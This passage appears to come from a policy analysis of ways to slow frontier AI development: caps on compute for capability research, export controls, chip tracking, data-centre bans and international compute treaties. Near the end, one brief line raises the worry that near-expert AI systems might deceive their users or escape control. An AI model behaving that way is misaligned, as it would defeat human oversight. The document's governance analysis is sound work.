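For a 15% cap, the same calculation gives a maximum delay of just under 13 months. That is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year, although they used a different model and the agreement may be partly luck. The delay depends heavily on how fast companies add chips. If compute doubled only once a year, the 20% cap could eventually cause a delay of almost 21 months.

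The table also illustrates the AI Futures Project's main complaint about a constant cap, which is that most of the delay comes too early. Half of the 7.3-month delay has built up by the time the capped company reaches the capability that an uncapped company would reach in 6 months. Extra time is likely to be worth more later, when AI is more dangerous and better at helping with safety research. Early time still has some value, since governments could use it to test the rules and companies to improve their security.

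A government could shift more of the delay to the later stages by lowering the percentage as AI improved. It could also limit research compute by amount instead of share. Westover's proposed limit of 10% of spending at the end of 2026 works roughly like this, because it would stay the same however many chips the company bought. Over a few years, the choice between a fixed share and a fixed amount could matter more than whether the first limit was 15% or 20%.

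Ending a cap risks a surge in capability research, because a company could move its chips back from serving customers almost at once. In the 20% example, capability research would have 3.3 times as much compute and move about 1.8 times as fast. The AI Futures Project worries about this surge mainly under international agreements, which could hold back much more compute for much longer than a domestic cap could.

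### Anthropic's delay and the software overhang

Anthropic has already slowed itself down slightly. Amodei announced in the November essay that the company had postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend, and to protect it from theft. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

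Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The main reason is the software overhang, because research continues during the delay. If methods double in efficiency every 4.5 months, a run that starts six weeks late can use methods that are about 24% more efficient. The company will probably also have more chips by then.

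Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the size of the delay, because a company can lose customers and prestige from a six-week delay that barely changes when AI becomes dangerous. Capping research leaves a smaller software overhang than only delaying training.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably speak out about such a public deception. Outsiders can't tell without records of how Anthropic used its compute before and during the delay. Embedded evaluators might be able to, if Anthropic lets them see those records and report on them.

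The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of models follow once AI is improving itself, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would delay progress by at most 12 weeks in total.

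Lifland is less dismissive and finds that the wait would have more effect than postponing the training run if Anthropic maintained it. The estimates below are all from the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
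| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Otherwise, a company that started using the new model on day 91 would regain much of the benefit. All the estimates depend on a model in which AI greatly speeds up its own research. If that doesn't happen, a waiting period would do less, but there would also be less need for one. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact numbers, because it reflects how much research each measure stops.

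### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

A cap frees compute but doesn't guarantee that safety researchers get any of it. A government that wants them to have more could take it either from capability research or from customers. Gan mainly asks which would be better.

The regulator in Gan's model tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each level of capability arrives. If it takes compute from customers, they lose service immediately, but better models aren't delayed. Taking compute from capability research instead gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once AI has surpassed the best human experts.

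Slowing down also adds a less obvious risk. Gan assumes that each increase in capability brings some danger, which is the same at any speed, and that each month in which people use a model that could do serious harm brings more. Slower progress means more of those months, so it makes AI safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to offset the added danger.

Gan starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. In the main case, customers can lose about two months' worth of their normal services during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The compute for extra safety research should then come from customers' share if they will be able to use most of the chips that capability research eventually releases, because they would benefit from finishing early. If they couldn't use those chips, they would lose less from a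 delay, and capability research should give up compute too.

If capability research takes more than 64% of a company's compute, however, the compute for safety should come from that research, regardless of how many chips customers could use later. Losing one percentage point of the company's compute is a smaller proportional cut to a larger research programme. It delays the end of the period by about 0.09 months when research has a 65% share, compared with 0.11 months when it has 50%.

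Real companies fall on both sides of that line. Anthropic's share filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Gan concludes from those figures that safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, which would suggest taking safety compute from customers instead, if they could use the chips released later. A rule that was right for one company could easily be wrong for another, or for the same company a year later.

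In the model, moving a constant share of compute from customers to safety research reduces the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Concentrating the safety research at the beginning reduces it to 51%. In that case, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at first, and the share falls back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the final level of capability. Early research is worth more because its results provide protection for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less, because the chips diverted early are fewer and would have run weaker models.

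These probabilities are assumed or calculated from assumptions, so they aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and chose a value for the productivity of safety research to fit the example's 40%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same kind of policy reduces it to 14%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would increase the danger, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh what researchers learned. The model shows the conditions under which slowing down would be safer, but not whether those conditions hold.

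Gan's main result seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's floors, which would increase customers' share at the expense of capability research. Much of the difference comes from how much each is willing to sacrifice. In Gan's main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of their services over the 18 months. If that limit is raised above about 30%, taking additional safety compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even when customers could use all the chips that capability research releases. This is because customers would have so little compute left that each further cut would hurt them badly. The AI Futures Project believes the danger justifies a sacrifice on that scale or larger, while someone who puts the risk at a few percent might not accept even the 11.5% loss.

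### Slowing down only if AI crosses a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP) doesn't think automated research justifies a slowdown yet. It wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and at what point. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from the dangerous work to serving customers, developing new applications, researching safety or strengthening society's defences against misuse. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

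IFP gives five criteria for any intervention before then. It should:

- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

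A 15% cap starting next month would do well on the second criterion, because customers would get far more compute. It would do badly on the first, because it would restrict harmless capability research along with the dangerous kind. It would also do badly on the third, because everyone would wait longer for better models even if the risks proved small. A lag would come closer to meeting the third criterion, because it has little effect unless AI is contributing a lot to research.

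The benefits delayed by a cap could be large. IFP mentions economic growth and new cures, and Amodei writes of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A cap would delay some benefits more than others. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers' share of compute grows to about two and a half times its size, so people could use existing models much more, but they would go without anything that only a better model could do. That might be a good trade for many businesses, but it would not help a patient whose cure depended on the next model.

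IFP also warns that doing nothing could lead to worse policy. If automated research caused a serious accident, frightened politicians might ban new data centres, which would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

The difficulty with a conditional rule is recognising the threshold and acting in time. The AI Futures Project points out that a government might change its mind before AI reaches the threshold. By the time everyone agreed that AI had crossed it, AI might already have crossed a more dangerous one. Westover adds that a company that slows down now is more credible than one that promises to stop later, and that governments would have little time to coordinate if the promise suddenly took effect.

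Even so, IFP and the AI Futures Project are closer than they first appear, because the AI Futures Project also has a threshold. It is confident that governments should pace AI aggressively once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether starting now would be clearly good or make little difference. They all support a moderate trial now, while IFP would prepare by collecting information, agreeing guidelines and developing ways to verify compliance. The two organisations differ mainly on how much evidence the government should require before it restricts companies, and a trial with a low floor for safety research could go ahead without resolving that disagreement.

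### Competitors in China

If a cap slows American companies but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead, which the AI Futures Project puts at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that to catch up if American progress stopped, about a year, because much Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and methods. A domestic slowdown could therefore last about a year at most if China kept going.

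Weak security also makes racing ahead less useful. Westover notes that researchers from a security start-up recently got into Anthropic's systems. If China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company trained it, moving faster would bring both countries closer to the danger without giving the United States much advantage. A company that slowed down and used the time to improve its security might have a larger lead when it mattered.

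Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the important American advantage is compute, not its research lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and this advantage should become more valuable as AI does more of the research. If American companies used 20% of their compute for capability research and Chinese companies used 66%, the United States would still be using about 2.7 times as much compute for that research as China.

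That comparison is less reassuring if China puts all its chips into one programme while American companies continue to work separately, an objection Parrack considers. At the end of 2025, all the AI compute in China came to roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI used. A combined Chinese programme that devoted 66% of that compute to capability research would have nearly four times as much research compute as OpenAI under a 20% cap. China would find it hard to combine so many scattered chips, and it needs some of them for other work. But the total American advantage is a poor measure of a single American company's position.

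Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project would also let American companies speed up again if China was about to overtake them. They could do so quickly, because the chips they had moved to serving customers would still be available for research. The possibility of such a surge makes ending a cap dangerous, but it would also give the United States some protection while the cap was in force.

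## Limits on chips, large training runs and data centres

A cap on capability research needs auditors who can examine a company's internal work and judge what each project is for. Rules on hardware need less access because outsiders can more easily count what they limit, such as the operations in a training run, the chips a buyer receives and the buildings that house them. Several of these rules are already law, but they all become less effective as better software lets the same hardware do more.

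### How governments count training operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Most laws express it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit rate, a plausible level for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours. If OpenAI had put all the chips it used at the end of 2025 into one run, it would have passed 10^25 operations in four hours and 10^26 in 40.

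The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, so its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. American rules have mostly used 10^26. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above that size, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. The developer of such a model must publish basic information before releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a risk framework.

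Compute is an attractive trigger for regulation because a company can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can check it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations could barely do arithmetic, and scores jumped once training compute reached that level.

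The count also depends on which computation a law includes. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for the main stage of training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate training data and 1 × 10^24 for later training. Most published estimates include only the final run of the main stage, which would put this model below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Under the Act, all three uses count, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the duties apply.

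Distillation can hide much more compute if a law ignores what went into the larger "teacher" model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of the more powerful model from which it partly learned. They would count the teacher's compute unless another developer had already released the teacher for anyone to use. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks, so that safety testing can't push a model over the compute threshold. That exemption brings back the problem of separating safety research from capability research, and they would make companies justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check.

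### What a tenfold gain in efficiency does to a threshold

Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the American threshold, and researchers then find methods that need a tenth of the compute. Another company could now train an equally capable model with 3 × 10^25 operations. That model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. It would still be above the European threshold, but another tenfold gain would reduce the compute needed to 3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

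Software efficiency has recently doubled every 4.5 months, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes about 15 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites older research that put the doubling time at nine months, in which case a tenfold gain would take about 30 months. If AI research sped itself up as in the calculation with an r of 1.39, the same gain would take about 11 months.

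Defenders of thresholds reply that they are meant to select models for closer scrutiny, not to settle whether a model is dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them this way and updating them regularly. The AI Act partly works this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk or change the threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three or six months. They would add a separate threshold for cost, because a company can keep its compute low by paying people to produce data that it would otherwise generate with AI.

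It isn't obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold, though. A regulator would have to raise it to single out the largest training runs, since the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. But to keep covering models of a given ability, the regulator would have to lower it by a factor of about six a year at the recent pace of progress. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. After two years of such reductions, a run costing about $350,000 would exceed the threshold, and the law would cover many universities and small companies.

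A rising threshold makes more sense for automated research. The companies likely to be the first to automate research are those that train the largest models and use hundreds of thousands of chips, so a high threshold will cover them even if it misses their imitators. Regulators could then learn about a dangerous ability and prepare for it before cheaper models acquired it. A threshold could also apply to a company's total compute, to cover companies that keep improving an old model instead of training a large new one. Identifying a company doesn't slow it down, so a threshold would affect the pace of research only if combined with another rule, such as disclosure or a cap.

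A ceiling on the size of training runs would directly limit the pace of AI progress, but improvements in software would make it less effective. If a government banned runs above 10^26 operations and software then became ten times as efficient, a company could legally achieve what would have taken 10^27 operations when the ban began. With an r of 1.39, efficiency would rise 32-fold in 14 months. The government would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and it would need information about companies' secret methods to decide how far.

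### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has since tightened the restrictions, loosened them and tightened them again.

| Date | Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing of chips and controls exports of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Mostly repealed |
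| January 2026 | Officials may approve sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 | In force |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need licences to provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force |
| December 2026 | Defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months | Proposed |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, set out the January 2026 rule in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had presumed that it would refuse sales of these chips to China, and now decides case by case. The seller has to show that American customers won't face delays, and an independent laboratory has to test samples of the chips. Shipments of each product to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American buyers had received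 a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive up to 500,000, which would equal about a quarter of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. President Trump agreed to allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

The November rule closes a different gap, which let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet without bringing them into China. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.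 An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, counted across any data centres that work as a linked group. Data centres already providing that much compute have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

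The 760-chip limit is tiny by a frontier company's standards, but it shows how better software weakens hardware rules. A customer just below the limit would need about 380 days to perform 10^25 operations. If training became ten times more efficient, the same customer could train an equally capable model in 38 days.

### What the Nvidia hearings showed about smuggling

Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want some of the chips in its data centres inspected,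 and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and told senators that the company can't control how chips move through the supply chain.

The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much. Epoch AI's estimates, though wide, remain more informative about the scale. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also mentioned reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A system for tracking chips would not detect this, because the chips would be where their owner had said they were.

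Anger over the hearing helped get three stalled bills into the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) identifies them as the AI Overwatch Act (which contains the Blackwell ban), the Chip Security Act (on tracking chips) and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that its supporters had softened it (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Equipment controls affect how many chips China can make years from now, so they would do little about an acceleration that ran its course on existing chips in 14 months.

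### Whether controls slow China or make it more efficient

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips has forced Chinese companies to find methods that need fewer of them. A company that can't buy more chips does have a stronger reason to economise, and DeepSeek's models reached high performance at low reported cost. But the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3 excluded much of the work behind it, and American companies also improved their efficiency quickly while buying every chip they could get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money.

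The size of either effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have developed without the controls. To make up for the ninefold American advantage in compute, Chinese companies would need methods nine times as efficient as American ones, which is a lead of about 14 months at the recent pace of software progress. They would also have to keep those methods secret, but Chinese developers publish many of their best models. If American companies copied the methods, the gap in compute would matter as much as before, and AI would advance faster in both countries.

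The controls may have a larger effect than China's short lag in released models suggests, because learning from a rival's model takes far fewer chips than running a large automated research workforce.

Chip controls are also limited as a tool for pacing AI research, because they change who gets the chips but not necessarily how many are made. TSMC can sell the same production capacity to American buyers, and the January rule explicitly gives those buyers priority. Even a control that worked perfectly could therefore give American companies more compute for capability research. It might still help a government that wanted to slow those companies down, by making a Chinese competitor less likely to overtake them, but on its own it restrains only the Chinese side.

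### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip, and owners would have to report each sale or move, much as they do with cars. Auditors could compare a company's inventory with the registry to check that the company had declared all its chips. No government has a complete registry. Exporters have to report some sales, and IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security continue to track where American chips are sold.

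Location checks would show whether a chip was still where the registry lists it. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. If a smuggler had moved the chip from Singapore to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The smuggler could try to extract the chip's key, or could disconnect the chip, in which case the missing reply would alert the seller but not reveal where the chip had gone.

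*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia designs the chips and is better placed than its trade association to judge what they can do.

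The version of the act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including replies to such signals and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move chips in or out beforehand, so inspections would need to be random or at very short notice.

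That version covers only chips going to or already in foreign countries, while most of the chips that American frontier companies use are in the United States. The act could make smuggling harder, but it would not reveal how those companies use their chips.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the American government require companies that rent out compute to check the identity of any customer using more than a certain amount, keep records and report customers that look risky. Banks already have to do similar checks and reporting. A compute provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over controls on chip sales.

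Export law now includes parts of this. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese buyer of H200s has to screen its own remote users, and the seller has to give the government a list of the users from China and several other countries. The November rule gives data centres abroad a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A general duty covering all large customers, including American ones, is still a proposal.

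Customers can evade these checks by using shell companies or by dividing their work among providers. A large training run is hard to divide because its chips have to exchange data constantly, but AI agents working on separate research projects need much less contact with one another. Automated research may therefore be easier to divide than the training runs that Egan and Heim mainly had in mind. Providers would have to share information about their customers to detect research divided in this way.

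Identity checks by cloud providers would reveal little about the largest customers, which are already well known. Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, so they would be checking themselves. The suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic can meter the compute they rent out and, if a law required it, cut it off. For frontier companies, cloud providers are more useful for independently reporting how much compute a tenant uses, though several have invested in the companies they would be reporting on.

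### Rules built into chips

Manufacturers could also build enforcement into the chips. A chip might stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence every few months, connect to no more than a set number of other chips, or keep a signed record of its computations that auditors could check. Such a record would support disclosure without requiring anyone to switch chips off.

Some of the parts exist. Recent Nvidia chips can prove cryptographically which software they have loaded, and Nvidia has sold slower chips in China to stay within export limits. But nobody has built a complete system that resists a determined owner with physical access to the chip. IFP wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry to test prototypes and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that much engineering remains. Nvidia opposes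 remote off-switches because a flaw in one could let an attacker disable chips everywhere.

Such rules would mostly apply to new chips, though these soon make up most of the stock. If every chip sold from January 2028 had to include such a mechanism, and the world's compute kept tripling each year, the new chips would supply about a quarter of all compute by the end of March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. They would supply two thirds by the end of the year. If AI research sped up sharply in early 2028, a company could move its most sensitive work to the older chips. Software updates could add some functions to existing chips sooner, but the chips' owners would have to install them and could remove them more easily than a circuit.

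### Bans on new data centres

The bluntest way to limit compute is to ban new data centres. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with the technology and that its benefits should not go only to the richest. The same month, more than 230 environmental groups demanded a moratorium on new data centres, citing pollution, water use and rising electricity bills. These concerns have little to do with automated research, so a ban could give many of its supporters what they want even if it did not slow that research.

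A ban on new data centres would be easy to check, because inspectors can see a building site from the air and don't have to decide whether a project counts as safety research. But companies would keep the chips they already had, and could replace them with new ones in the same buildings. On Nvidia's published figures, its B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as the H100 on about 1.4 times the power, so a site with a fixed electricity supply could gain about 60% more compute by switching.

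IFP objects that a ban would also block beneficial uses of AI. It recommends instead that Congress ensure companies can build data centres and get enough electricity for them, partly to preserve the American lead over China. A ban in one country would also encourage companies to build elsewhere, as American companies already do.

IFP's objection becomes stronger when we consider how a company would divide a fixed stock of chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 64% of the compute and customers take 21%. If the company could not add chips, it could still give capability research a fifth more compute by cutting customers' share to about 8%. The loss of revenue would discourage this, but a company that expected automated research to put it far ahead might accept the loss. A cap on capability research would instead leave more compute for customers.

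If experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, a lasting ban on new data centres could hold back every company in the country. Otherwise, it would mainly protect the companies that already have the most chips. Computing power could also surge after a ban ended, because chip factories would not have to close during it and companies could install any chips they had stockpiled once construction resumed.

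## International agreements on compute

A government can slow its own AI companies but has little direct power over foreign ones, which may catch up and build a dangerous system anyway. Fear of this gives every government a reason not to slow down first. Proposed solutions include a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, a worldwide halt, and threats to sabotage any country that tries to pull ahead. All of them require countries to know how rivals are using their chips.

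### How far one country can get alone

If the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If only the United States and China paused, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe.

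The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year is longer because it accounts for China copying American models and methods. Combined with a gap of four to eight months, the estimate implies that China on its own would move at a third to two thirds of the recent American pace.

Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the frontier partly to talent and partly to distillation and loopholes in export controls. The company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation and wants to preserve the American lead. If the United States managed to block distillation, that lead would grow, but a slowdown in American AI development would do less to slow China's.

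Copying therefore gives a cautious government a little extra time. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide several years and perhaps decades.

### Plan A, a managed slowdown

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement on compute. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a fictional history, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this history, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Buteau calls the plan "a compute treaty, not a set of voluntary lab promises".

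The plan starts with a pause of about a year on training new models. Governments install equipment in data centres to check that the chips only run existing models. Later, they allow training that they can also check. AI reaches the level of top human experts about five years into the deal. Superintelligence follows about five years after that, provided researchers are very confident that it will do what people intend.

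All AI research becomes public, not just the safety research that the group's domestic proposal covers. This makes it easier to check what each country is doing and lets more people work on safety.

The plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter China and the United States from abandoning the deal and switching their chips back to capability research. Each country would build some data centres where the other could destroy them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia.

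### Plan S, a halt

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would stop AI's general capabilities from advancing while letting people keep using existing models. Participants in the debate over Plan A call this kind of halt Plan S. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed that many operations in about 24 minutes. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Further training of an existing model couldn't exceed 10^23 operations.

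Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed used earlier for large training runs, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so an illegal run that large on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. But they could reach 10^22 in 18 days, so the chip limit does less to enforce the lower threshold.

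The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think the limits on training would soon fail otherwise. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, as it has more recently, this would take two and a half years. Without the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues would rather monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the research, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

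| | Plan A | Plan S (MIRI's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How fast AI becomes more capable | Training above 10^24 operations, large unmonitored groups of chips, and research towards superintelligence |
| Who must join | The United States and China first, then other countries | The United States and China first, with the aim of including every country |
| How countries enforce it | Monitoring of compute, public research and the threat to destroy data centres | Inspections, intelligence, export controls and sanctions, then action to disrupt a project |
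| When it ends | Superintelligence after about ten years, if researchers are confident that it is safe | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |

Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for ending the halt. They suggest that researchers should first spend years successfully solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work, and that a globally monitored project should build any superintelligence.

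Plan S is simpler to run because nobody has to keep deciding which more capable system is safe enough to train. As Westover argued about risk ceilings for companies, nobody yet knows how to make that decision reliably. Plan A's defenders reply that better AI would help with safety research, and that an agreement might not last long enough for people to do that research without AI's help. One Plan A author puts the chance that an international deal would collapse or badly weaken within five years at 35% to 40%. If the risk stayed the same for another five years, the chance over Plan A's full ten years would be 58% to 64%.

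That is a serious problem for Plan A, which depends on ten years of cooperation, and a worse one for Plan S, which requires a halt lasting decades. If the deal failed after three years, Plan A would have produced better AI systems and the safety research done with them, while Plan S would mainly have given people more time. The choice depends largely on whether people could safely use near-expert AI for that research. If such systems might deceive their users or escape, Plan A would create the danger it is meant to help prevent.

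### Deterrence and preparation without a treaty

States might restrain one another without an agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missiles. MAIM's proponents think this could be stable if states explained in advance how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside them.

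Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, treats mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM, but Plan A's threats support an agreement with rules and monitoring. Under MAIM alone, each state would have to guess how much progress its rivals would tolerate, and those rivals would have to notice a dangerous project in time. Automated research makes detection harder, because rivals might not notice a company moving chips from customers to research.

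IFP wants the United States to prepare for international cooperation but, as in its domestic proposals, to leave the decision on slowing down for later. It wants American officials to use their AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on both.

### How rivals could check each other's compute

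*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors need to confirm that a country's declared models and outputs came from the computations it describes, that the models, data and code follow the rules, that all the chips in known data centres are accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so doing three of them perfectly would be of little use if the fourth were weak.

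Scher and colleagues would find data centres by combining chip supply chain records with compulsory reporting, power consumption data, intelligence and inspections of sites that another country found suspicious. Inspectors would then compare the declared work at each site with what its chips could have done. If a site has 100,000 H100s but the declared work accounts for only 90,000, the other 10,000 could exceed Plan S's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days.

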